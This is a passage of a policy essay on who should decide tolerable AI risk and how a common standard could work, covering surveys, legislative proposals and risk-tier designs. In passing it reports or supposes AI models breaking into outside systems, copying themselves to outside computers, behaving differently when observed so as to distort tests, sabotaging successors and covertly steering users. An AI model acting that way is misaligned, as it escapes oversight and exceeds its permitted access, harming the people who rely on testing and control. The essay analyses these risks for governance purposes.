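Legislatures have the strongest claim to decide the general level, because voters can remove politicians who accept too much risk or too little. Legislatures can also weigh AI against the other things voters want, such as hospitals and defence. But in surveys of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, AI ranked below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*). The paper notes that when few voters care about an issue, elites and institutions mostly determine the policy. A law on AI may therefore reflect lobbying more than public opinion.

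Regulators can hire specialists, inspect companies and revise a limit when the evidence changes. But they are unelected and depend on the companies for much of their information. Being unelected matters less when elected politicians approve the main principles, which is one reason to support the British taskforce's proposal that the government itself should define tolerable risk for nuclear power. A regulator also needs a clear remit. According to The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps*, Australia has regulators for AI in medicine and aviation but none for general-purpose AI.

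Courts give reasons, hear both sides and protect minorities whom a legislature might ignore. But they decide only the cases people bring them, and judges have no special knowledge of how much risk is worth taking. In 1980 the US Supreme Court struck down a strict workplace limit on benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, because the regulator had not shown that existing exposure posed a significant risk. The leading opinion suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of death was clearly insignificant and that a reasonable person might well consider one in a thousand significant. The regulator still had to choose a point between those figures, which differ by a factor of a million.

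Germany's Constitutional Court addressed the limits of its own role in 1978, when it considered a new type of nuclear reactor at Kalkar. It ruled that parliament had to make the fundamental decision for or against the technology. It also held that citizens have to live with some residual risk, because a demand for absolute safety would rule out almost any use of technology.

Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, bring together engineers who can turn a general aim into a test. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) recommends that they write the test only after a public process has chosen the acceptable failure rate. If that process allowed one dangerous error per 10,000 uses of a medical system, a standards committee could then specify how many trials a developer must run. About 30,000 independent trials without a dangerous error would give 95 per cent confidence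 that the system meets the limit.

This division of labour is sensible because companies send many of the engineers who sit on standards committees, while few patients or job applicants have the time or money to attend. *Bounding the Black Box* adds that no major jurisdiction has yet taken the first step. Regulators will find that step harder than it was in aviation, because AI is taking over decisions that people used to make by instinct, in areas such as emergency medicine, and there is no record of agreed failure rates to copy.

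### Citizens' assemblies and international bodies

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen at random who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended liberalising the abortion law, and 66 per cent of voters supported the change in a 2018 referendum. An assembly can spend several weekends on a difficult trade-off, which few voters will do, and its members have no careers in the industry to protect.

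An assembly of 99 people cannot authorise a risk on behalf of millions. In Ireland, the voters made the final decision. Random selection also gives unreliable answers when opinion is closely divided. If the public splits evenly on whether to accept a risk, two assemblies of 99 will start with opposite majorities half the time. Discussion might lead them to agree, but the outcome might also depend on which experts the organisers invited. An assembly is therefore better at explaining what informed citizens care about than at choosing a numerical limit.

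International bodies are the natural place to handle harms that cross borders, because if one country sets a strict limit and another sets none, people in the first country still face the risk. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the economist Kenneth Rogoff (2026) warned that the United States and China could create "hazards that no country can contain". He thinks winning the AI race would matter little in that case.

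Even countries that are close partners rarely agree on a level of risk. A review of seven EU countries by the Danish Environmental Protection Agency found significant differences in how they decide whether industrial sites are safe enough. Germany did not assess the frequency of accidents. Global aviation has common safety standards, but a country that cannot follow one can usually notify the others that its own rules differ. That flexibility keeps countries in the system, but it would be much less useful for loss of control, where a single exception might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

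### What do people want?

In 2025 researchers at the University of Queensland surveyed 933 Australians about the risks of AI. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94 per cent expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, and only 23 per cent trusted technology companies to ensure its safety. Eighty per cent would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Half would not accept even a 1 per cent risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

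The "4,000 times" in the title compares deaths. Commercial flights kill about 150 people a year, and 4,000 times that is 600,000, or roughly five full Boeing Dreamliners a day, which is how Noetel illustrates the risk. Noetel attributes it to expert forecasters but does not show the calculation. The forecasting tournament of 2022 gives almost the same result. The superforecasters' 2.13 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 included a 0.38 per cent chance of extinction. If the lesser catastrophes kill 800 million people and extinction kills 8 billion, the expected number of deaths is:

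0.0038 × 8 billion + 0.0175 × 800 million = 44.4 million

Over 75 years, that is about 590,000 deaths a year, or 3,900 times the number from aviation. The specialists' estimates of 12 per cent for catastrophe and 3 per cent for extinction give a ratio of about 28,000, close to the "30,000 times" that Noetel also mentions.

The figure of 600,000 deaths a year is an average over possible futures, not a count of people AI is killing now. The size of the gap also depends on the benchmark. Spread over the world's population, those deaths are an annual risk of about 1 in 13,000 per person, just inside HSE's upper limit for the public. Aviation's 150 deaths come to about 1 in 53 million, far below the level HSE calls broadly acceptable. An Australian who wants AI to be as safe as flying is asking for much more than British regulators normally ask of a factory. They may also be thinking of a single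 use of a chatbot rather than a possible one-off catastrophe.

People's answers about delay also depend on what they think they would give up. If a ten-year delay cut the risk from 5 to 0.5 per cent, it would save 360 million lives on average, assuming the catastrophe would kill everyone. About 620 million people will die of all causes during those ten years, so the delay would save lives overall unless AI could have prevented more than 58 per cent of those deaths. If the catastrophe killed only a tenth of humanity, the break-even point would be about 6 per cent. In a discussion of an earlier survey, *Australians are concerned about AI risks*, one of the researchers admitted that clearer trade-offs might have changed the answers.

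The refusal of a 1 per cent risk is the more striking result, because the question did mention large benefits. Someone with 40 years left to live would gain more than 19 years on average by accepting. Many people evidently do not judge a risk to everyone by their own life expectancy, or do not believe that the benefits would arrive. What the result implies also depends on the theory of legitimacy. The half who refused are enough to rule out the risk if everyone must consent, but the country is almost evenly split if a majority can decide.

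Other polls support the general picture but not a particular limit. In the Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), 69 per cent chose strict rules when forced to choose between strict and minimal ones, and 46 per cent thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults published by the Future of Life Institute, asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations were the top three choices, and the companies that develop the technology came fourth. People who knew least about AI's current abilities put the companies first.

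Both organisations campaign for stricter rules, and people often agree with what a pollster suggests. Among respondents who worked in AI, 52 per cent supported unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development was their most popular option, so some must have supported both.

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a study linked to Oxford University and the OECD, 166 of the 379 invited experts took part. They generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that conflicts of interest could lead companies to underestimate risks. They did not agree on how to justify a particular threshold. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never directly asked whether thresholds were a good idea, so the survey may overstate how desirable the experts thought thresholds were.

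### Does talk of extinction crowd out other harms?

If dramatic warnings about AI make people forget about discrimination, public opinion will be a poor guide to how regulators should divide their attention. In 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether such warnings distract people from immediate harms, using more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. They worried more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe throughout.

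This is good evidence that people can worry about both, but it does not show that institutions can give both equal attention. The EU's Code kept loss of control on its compulsory list and removed discrimination, regardless of public opinion.

Extinction may also be a poor subject for winning public support. When Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people, extinction was the least effective theme for mobilising them in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most potential. They recommend that campaigners build support for reducing AI's risks by talking about these everyday concerns. This may be effective politics, but it weakens the claim that voters have authorised a particular limit, because someone who signs a petition to protect children from chatbots has not said what chance of human extinction is tolerable.

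### Should the decision-maker depend on the harm?

People at risk of discrimination by AI often know things that developers do not. Dutch parents in the childcare-benefits scandal, for example, knew how harsh the repayment rules were. Affected groups also have a good claim to help choose between conflicting measures of fairness, such as equal pass rates and equal error rates.

Members of an affected group do not all want the same thing. A woman who scores just below the pass mark on a hiring test gains from equal pass rates, while a woman well above it gains nothing and may resent the suggestion that she was held to a lower standard. A majority also cannot give up other members' rights. If 90 per cent of women were happy with a biased hiring tool because it saved time, the other 10 per cent could still take the employer to court. Affected groups should therefore help decide what to measure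 and what to fix first, while legislatures and courts define what is unlawful.

Loss of control could harm everyone, but very few people have any say over the companies involved. In Saeri, Graham and colleagues' *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable to AI's risks. They assigned most of the responsibility for addressing those risks to developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies. This division is common in safety regulation, as when airline passengers rely on inspectors, but it becomes a problem of legitimacy when the people at risk cannot vote for those who appoint the regulators. The United States is home to several of the leading developers but only about 4 per cent of the world's population.

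Future generations cannot vote. Wales has a commissioner who speaks for them, but the commissioner mainly advises public bodies and reviews their decisions, and cannot block a project. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court went further and ruled against part of a climate law because it left too much of the burden of cutting emissions until after 2030, but the people who brought that case were already alive. An international agreement is the best available substitute for the consent of everyone at risk, but governments would have to include the interests of future people deliberately, because future people cannot vote them out.

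Whoever sets the tolerable level of **political manipulation** should have some independence from government, since the party in power may benefit from such manipulation. Ministers with the power to define political bias in chatbots can define it in their own favour. In July 2025, for example, President Trump ordered American agencies to buy only language models that met the administration's standard of ideological neutrality. A government is entitled to choose its own software, but the same power over every chatbot in the country would let it influence what voters read about its record.

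In many countries, independent commissions already supervise elections or broadcasting. A similar body could audit chatbots, publish its tests and answer to parliament as a whole. Somebody would still have to appoint its members, and unelected officials who judge political speech can also do harm. The body should therefore look for deception and hidden changes to a chatbot's instructions, and leave voters to judge the opinions in its answers.

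### Who would decide under the latest proposals?

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would give the decision to different people.

| Proposal | Who would decide? | Main claim to legitimacy | Who would have little say? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three US bills and drafts** | A federal regulator, under a law passed by Congress | Democratic authorisation | People outside the United States |
| **OpenAI's call for limits** | AI companies, by agreement | Expertise | Everyone outside the companies |
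| **Manchester Compact** | National governments | Agreement between states | People whose governments do not sign |
| **Superintelligence statement** | Scientists and the public together | Expertise and consent | Unclear, as nobody has defined the public |

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, whereas the FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. If a law doesn't set the level of risk that justifies blocking a model, officials have to decide it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would have Congress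 make that choice itself by outlawing the technology.

None of the three would override stronger state laws. *The Myth of Inevitability* (Rubenstein, 2026) argues that if Congress fails to act, the states have a political opportunity, and perhaps a moral duty, to protect their citizens. State legislatures have as good a democratic claim as Congress to protect their own voters. But a developer that sells one model nationwide may follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere, including in states whose voters had no say in them.

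In November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

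If companies agreed on a limit, each would be under less pressure to take risks just because its rivals do. But an agreement would not resolve Abrahamsen and Aven's objection, because all the companies share an interest in a lenient limit. The limits would be more legitimate if a public body chose them and the companies supplied the evidence.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Because the G20 includes both the United States and China, it is a more useful forum than a national parliament for addressing loss of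 control. But most countries are not members in their own right, and a promise to keep humans in control does not specify what chance of failure is tolerable.

The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 went furthest towards requiring consent. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Developers are far from having that buy-in. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 16 per cent of Americans wanted companies to develop superhuman AI as fast as possible or through normal business processes, while 64 per cent wanted them never to develop it or to wait until it was shown to be safe and controllable.

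The signatories did not specify how strong the buy-in must be or who must give it. If every country had to agree, any one of nearly 200 governments could block the measure. If a majority of the world's people were enough, it could pass without any votes from Europe or the United States.

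## What could a single standard look like?

Whoever has the authority to set a tolerable level of risk must also choose what form the standard takes. It could set one numerical limit for all harms, ban certain things outright, rank harms on a common scale of severity, or specify only the procedure for choosing a test. Three earlier examples show how each design would work: a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance that loss of control kills 800 million people, a hiring tool that deprives a disadvantaged group of 60,000 interviews a year, and a companion app that uses guilt to make a million users pay £30 each.

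### One limit on expected loss

Suppose a regulator limits the expected loss from each harm to £10 million a year per product, valuing a death at £1 million and a lost interview at £500. All three examples exceed the limit.

| | Expected loss now | What the limit would allow |
|---|---|---|
| **Loss of control** | £80 billion | A yearly chance of 1 in 80 million |
| **Hiring tool** | £30 million | 20,000 lost interviews, or a gap of two-thirds of a point |
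| **Companion app** | £30 million | About 333,000 manipulated users |

Koessler and colleagues favour equal limits because they allocate safety effort consistently, but concede that a regulator could get the same benefit from risk estimates without setting any limit. Equal limits can also direct the effort badly. Suppose £1 million would cut the hiring tool's yearly loss from £10 million to £2 million, while £40 million would cut another product's loss from £12 million to £10 million. Equal limits require the company to spend the £40 million to prevent £2 million of harm, but not to spend the £1 million that would prevent £8 million.

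Another advantage of a limit is that if a regulator sets it before a company estimates the risk, the company cannot decide afterwards that whatever level it found is acceptable.

The design still works badly for all three harms. No developer could demonstrate a 1 in 80 million chance of catastrophe, because the chance of a mistake in its argument would be far larger. The hiring tool's vendor could treat 20,000 lost interviews as an allowance. The limit would not cover a covert political campaign that cost its targets no money.

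Weighing benefits against the loss creates a further problem for manipulation. Shipping regulators used a ratio from aviation to work out how much benefit justifies the risk of one death, and measured benefit by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue may leave out much of AI's value, such as scientific advances. Using revenue would also mean counting the £30 million that the companion app takes from manipulated users as a benefit.

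### Prohibitions, with ALARP below them

A regulator could instead forbid some things outright and require companies to reduce other risks as far as reasonably practicable. Campaigners call such prohibitions **red lines**. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea partly to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which ban certain risks rather than managing them.

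In September 2025, campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* during the UN General Assembly. Its supporters include 15 winners of Nobel Prizes or Turing Awards. That December, 76 experts from 16 countries met in London to discuss where to draw the red lines. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* lists ideas that had notable support at the meeting, though not full consensus.

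For **loss of control**, the ideas included bans on models that update their own weights in real time and on giving advanced models direct access to the hardware they run on. An inspector can check whether a developer has broken either ban. A ban on "losing control" would instead forbid an outcome, which amounts to requiring that its probability be zero.

But a line that is easy to check may have little to do with the danger. A participant in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that the more concrete a red line for self-improving AI is, the further it gets from the risk people worry about. The experts in London noted that a model without access to some resource could persuade a person to get it for the model. Another participant in the study, who used to work at a frontier AI company, called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the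 most trustworthy".

For **manipulation**, the London meeting discussed banning systems with "superhuman persuasion" abilities. AI has already out-argued champion debaters, so such a ban, read strictly, would cover existing models, including one that helps smokers quit. Hidden loyalty, where a company secretly designs a system to serve the company's interests instead of the user's, is a better candidate for a ban. This would cover a chatbot that covertly campaigns for its developer's preferred policies, even if it persuaded very few people.

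For **discrimination**, the nearest ideas were bans on letting AI decide criminal sentences and a right to contest decisions made with AI. GPD (2026), a digital rights organisation, calls for red lines on social scoring and predictive policing. The hiring tool would violate none of these, except perhaps the right to contest. But a regulator could forbid companies from selling a tool they know marks people down because of their race or sex. ALARP would then apply to undetected bias.

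*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer. It found that their prohibitions address how a system is used nearly four times as often as what it can do, so enforcement can begin only after harm occurs. That delay may be tolerable for a fraudulent chatbot, but not for an irreversible loss of control.

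Below the red lines, this design still needs a price for each harm. Halving the hiring tool's gap would restore 30,000 interviews, worth £15 million at £500 each. Near the limit of tolerability, the nuclear industry multiplies the value of a benefit by ten to set how much must be spent to achieve it. By that rule, the vendor would have to spend up to £150 million to halve the gap. If an interview could be worth anything from £50 to £5,000, the maximum required spending ranges from £15 million to £1.5 billion.

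### A shared ladder of severity

A regulator could rank harms instead of pricing them. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) propose standard tiers for advanced AI, based on numbers where possible and on scenarios elsewhere. The full version of a harmful scenario would define the top tier, and partial versions the lower ones. They consider damage to fundamental rights and to the information environment inherently hard to quantify.

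They do not supply a ladder that covers all three harms, but one might look like this:

| Class | Highest tolerable yearly chance | Loss of control | Discrimination | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Minor** | No limit, if the company corrects it | A model ignores an instruction and staff stop it | Tests find a small gap and the vendor removes it | A chatbot exaggerates a product's merits |
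| **Serious** | 1 in 10 | A model breaks into an outside system | A tool costs tens of thousands of people an interview | An app tricks a million users into paying |
| **Severe** | 1 in 1,000 | A model copies itself to outside computers, and removing it takes weeks | Most employers in an industry use the same biased tool | A hidden campaign changes the result of an election |
| **Catastrophic** | 1 in 1 million | People permanently lose control | A group loses access to good schools and jobs for a generation | Hidden influence over voters and regulators becomes impossible to reverse |

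The break-ins by Anthropic's models were near misses, but they would count as serious on this ladder, so a regulator could act on them without first estimating the chance of human extinction. The hiring tool and the companion app would both fail, because each is almost certain to do serious harm.

The "no limit" for minor harms is necessary. In an illustration by Caputo and colleagues, an 85 per cent chance of a relatively insignificant harm might be acceptable and a 95 per cent chance unacceptable. A widely used hiring tool with any bias is almost certain to harm somebody, so such a limit would forbid even a tool much fairer than human recruiters.

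The hardest part is deciding which harms belong in the same row, such as whether a biased tool that dominates an industry is as bad as a model that spreads across the internet for weeks. The ladder lets people see and dispute that judgement, which is better than hiding it in a price. But ranks cannot be added, so if a thousand vendors each sell a tool that does "serious" harm, the table doesn't show when the total becomes severe.

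### One procedure with different tests

A standard could also leave the limits open and specify how to choose the right kind of test. The best-known scheme of this type comes from Klinke and Renn's *A New Approach to Risk Evaluation and Management* (2002). They assess each risk on nine criteria, including probability, extent of damage, uncertainty, persistence, unfairness and potential to cause social conflict. They then sort risks into six classes named after figures and stories from Greek antiquity, such as Damocles, who had to sit under a sword hung by a single hair.

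| Class | Main features | Example | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sword of Damocles** | Very unlikely but disastrous; both facts fairly well known | Nuclear plants | Risk-based |
| **Cyclops** | Severe damage, but uncertain probability | Earthquakes | Risk-based |
| **Pythia** | Uncertain damage and probability | Genetic engineering | Precautionary |
| **Pandora's box** | Uncertain, widespread, persistent and irreversible | Long-lasting chemical pollutants | Precautionary |
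| **Cassandra** | Likely and severe, but delayed, so people ignore it | Climate change | Deliberative |
| **Medusa** | Low risk according to experts, but frightening to the public | Electromagnetic fields | Deliberative |

Under a risk-based strategy, regulators calculate probability and damage and set priorities accordingly. A precautionary strategy relies on containment, monitoring and safer substitutes. A deliberative strategy brings the public into the decision, because people disagree about values or do not trust the experts.

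**Loss of control** can fall into several classes. Defined broadly, it is a Pythia, because the damage could range from a failed experiment to extinction. A narrow definition includes only cases where the damage is certainly enormous, leaving only the probability unknown. That makes it a Cyclops and changes the strategy from precautionary to risk-based, which is odd, because narrowing the definition to the worst cases should not reduce the need for precaution. Gradual loss of control looks more like Pandora's box, or like Cassandra to someone who already thinks it likely.

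Discrimination is closest to the Cassandra class of risk, since it is nearly certain and much of the damage to people's careers comes later. Public deliberation is a good way to choose between conflicting measures of fairness, but not to deal with a company that knows its tool marks down Black applicants, because a court can settle that without it.

**Manipulation** is harder to classify. The companion app's harm is measurable, so a risk-based strategy would be enough. Covert political influence might be a Medusa, since the measured effects are small and the public is worried, or a Pythia, since the most skilful campaigns may never be detected. A developer would prefer the Medusa class, because its remedy is largely to inform people and win their trust. The criterion of social conflict is also open to abuse, because a chatbot could lower its own score by persuading people not to worry about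 chatbots.

The scheme's main strength is that a risk can change class as evidence improves. If researchers learned how often models sabotage their successors, regulators could replace a precautionary strategy with a calculated limit. Its main weakness is that a strategy does not specify how much risk is tolerable. Two regulators could follow the procedure and still permit very different levels of risk, as two companies can under the EU's Code.

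The results for all four designs are as follows.

| Design | Loss of control | Discrimination | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One limit on expected loss** | Nobody could show compliance | Turns known bias into a quota | Catches lost money but misses covert politics |
| **Prohibitions with ALARP** | Controls specific designs and permissions, but may miss the danger | Good for known bias; needs a price for the rest | Good for hidden loyalty, poor for persuasive power |
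| **Shared ladder** | Good for near misses; the top class depends on forecasts | Good for a single tool; cannot add up many | Good once somebody detects it |
| **One procedure** | Precautionary or risk-based, depending on the definition | Good for disputes about fairness, poor for known bias | Varies with the case and is easy to misclassify |

### Separate limits can add up

A product can meet a separate limit for each danger and still create a large total risk. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates commercial rocket launches in the United States, used to have separate limits for debris, toxic gas and distant blast effects. Each danger could cause no more than 30 expected casualties per million launches, so the total could reach 90 per million. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced the three limits with a single limit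 of 100 per million on their combined risk.

The FAA expressed the new limit to one significant figure, so a launch with an estimate of 149 in a million also passes. The highest permitted total therefore rose by about two-thirds. The US Air Force had conducted more than 5,000 launches under the old limit before relaxing its own rules, which gave the FAA some evidence that the change was safe, but AI developers have no comparable record.

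A merged limit also lets one danger account for nearly all of the permitted risk. The FAA's *Waiver of Acceptable Risk Restriction for Launch* describes a launch in which the first stage of a Falcon 9 rocket would fly back to its launch site. The estimated risk was 86 casualties per million launches, almost all from debris. That is nearly three times the old limit for debris, but below the merged limit.

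Other limits stop an operator from concentrating the danger on a few people. Under the rules in force in August 2026, listed in eCFR's *Safety criteria*, a launch may not expose any member of the public to more than a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a casualty. Further limits cover aircraft and critical assets.

A merged limit for AI makes most sense for catastrophes, where many small chances can add up to a large one. Caputo and colleagues point out that discussions often focus on individual companies, although society bears the risk from all of them together.

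Including discrimination in the same risk allowance would be a mistake. The FAA could combine its three dangers because it measures all of them in casualties. A combined allowance for AI would let a developer make up for more bias with a better shutdown system, which would not help the people denied job interviews because of that bias.

### Baselines can drift

Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit marginal risk, meaning the risk that AI adds, when AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, rather than creating a new one, such as a rogue AI. They want regulators to state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. On this view, a regulator would limit how much AI increases discrimination and manipulation, but would limit the total risk from loss of control.

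A moving baseline lets small increases in risk accumulate. If each new model is allowed to be 10 per cent riskier than the riskiest one already on sale, ten releases could raise the risk to 2.6 times the original. Companies could also include in the baseline systems they expect their rivals to release. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

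Human recruiters are the natural baseline for a hiring tool, but if nearly every employer adopts such tools, few human decisions will be left to compare them with. A regulator can limit drift in the baseline by measuring it once and keeping that measurement, and by limiting the total risk as well as the increase over the baseline.

### Companies can aim for a low estimate

A company that wants a low risk estimate can get one by making several modest changes. If an estimate multiplies five probabilities, reducing each by a fifth cuts the result by two-thirds. Koessler and colleagues suggest having a different assessor estimate each step. For a biological attack, one person would estimate how much AI helps attackers get the materials, and another would estimate how much it helps them release the weapon. This makes it harder to adjust the total, but it does not help if the company chooses only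 optimistic assessors.

A company can also lower its risk estimate by narrowing the period or the harms it covers. Koessler and colleagues note that a 12-month period would fit the business cycle but could leave out a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. The regulator should therefore define both the period and the harms before anyone makes an estimate.

A model can distort the results of tests for loss of control, which is mostly not a problem with the other harms. The Future Society notes that some advanced models have behaved differently when they detected that people were observing them. An auditor can check a vendor's claims about bias by changing the names on a few thousand CVs, but has no equally simple check for a model that behaves well only during tests.

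### What regulators can count may crowd out the rest

Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators may want to start with harms that are relatively easy to measure, such as deaths, but say they should not neglect discrimination and disinformation. Work that starts with the measurable harms can easily stay limited to them. Jackson and colleagues, for example, leave algorithmic bias out of their research agenda and concentrate on catastrophic misuse and some forms of loss of control. Several participants in the London discussion of manipulation feared that if companies demanded quantifiable evidence before acting, nobody would ever address some systemic harms.

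Discrimination gets left out because it has no accepted conversion into deaths or money, not because it is hard to measure. Researchers have measured it far more precisely than loss of control, using hundreds of thousands of CVs. A single limit on expected loss makes this omission more likely, while the ladder and the prohibitions make it less likely because they allow a separate measure for each harm.

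### The case for no common standard

Other industries manage without a single standard of tolerable risk. Behrens and Özcan describe how American food regulators set maximum levels of pesticide residue, while nuclear regulators limit the chance of damage to a reactor core. Countries also set different standards for core damage. France's limit of 1 in 100,000 a year is ten times stricter than the American one, and Britain relies less on numbers. Regulators can make food and electricity safer without measuring pesticide residue and reactor damage on the same scale.

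Separate standards also leave each harm to people who understand it. Courts have decades of experience in judging whether a hiring test is justified, and consumer agencies know how companies trap subscribers. Neither has to wait for forecasters to agree on the risk of extinction. A mistake in one standard would affect only that standard, whereas a badly chosen common unit would distort all three. Separate limits also prevent anyone from using progress on shutdown systems to excuse discrimination.

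The main objection to regulating the three harms separately is that the same model can cause all of them, and a remedy for one may worsen another. For example, if engineers make a model more obedient to its developer, it becomes easier to shut down, but the developer can also more easily use it to secretly steer users. A regulator responsible only for loss of control would approve the change, even though one responsible only for manipulation might oppose it.

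Relying on existing regulators would also leave gaps. Schwab and colleagues found that four in five of the bodies involved in governing AI had mandates older than general-purpose AI. Duties mostly fell on the organisations that use or sell AI applications. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction they studied had a binding rule requiring developers to evaluate their models.

These objections are strong reasons for regulators to work together but weaker reasons to set a common limit. The regulators could inspect a model jointly, share the results and examine each proposed remedy for its effects on the other harms. But when a remedy reduced one harm and increased another, they would still need some view of how the two compare to decide whether to adopt it.
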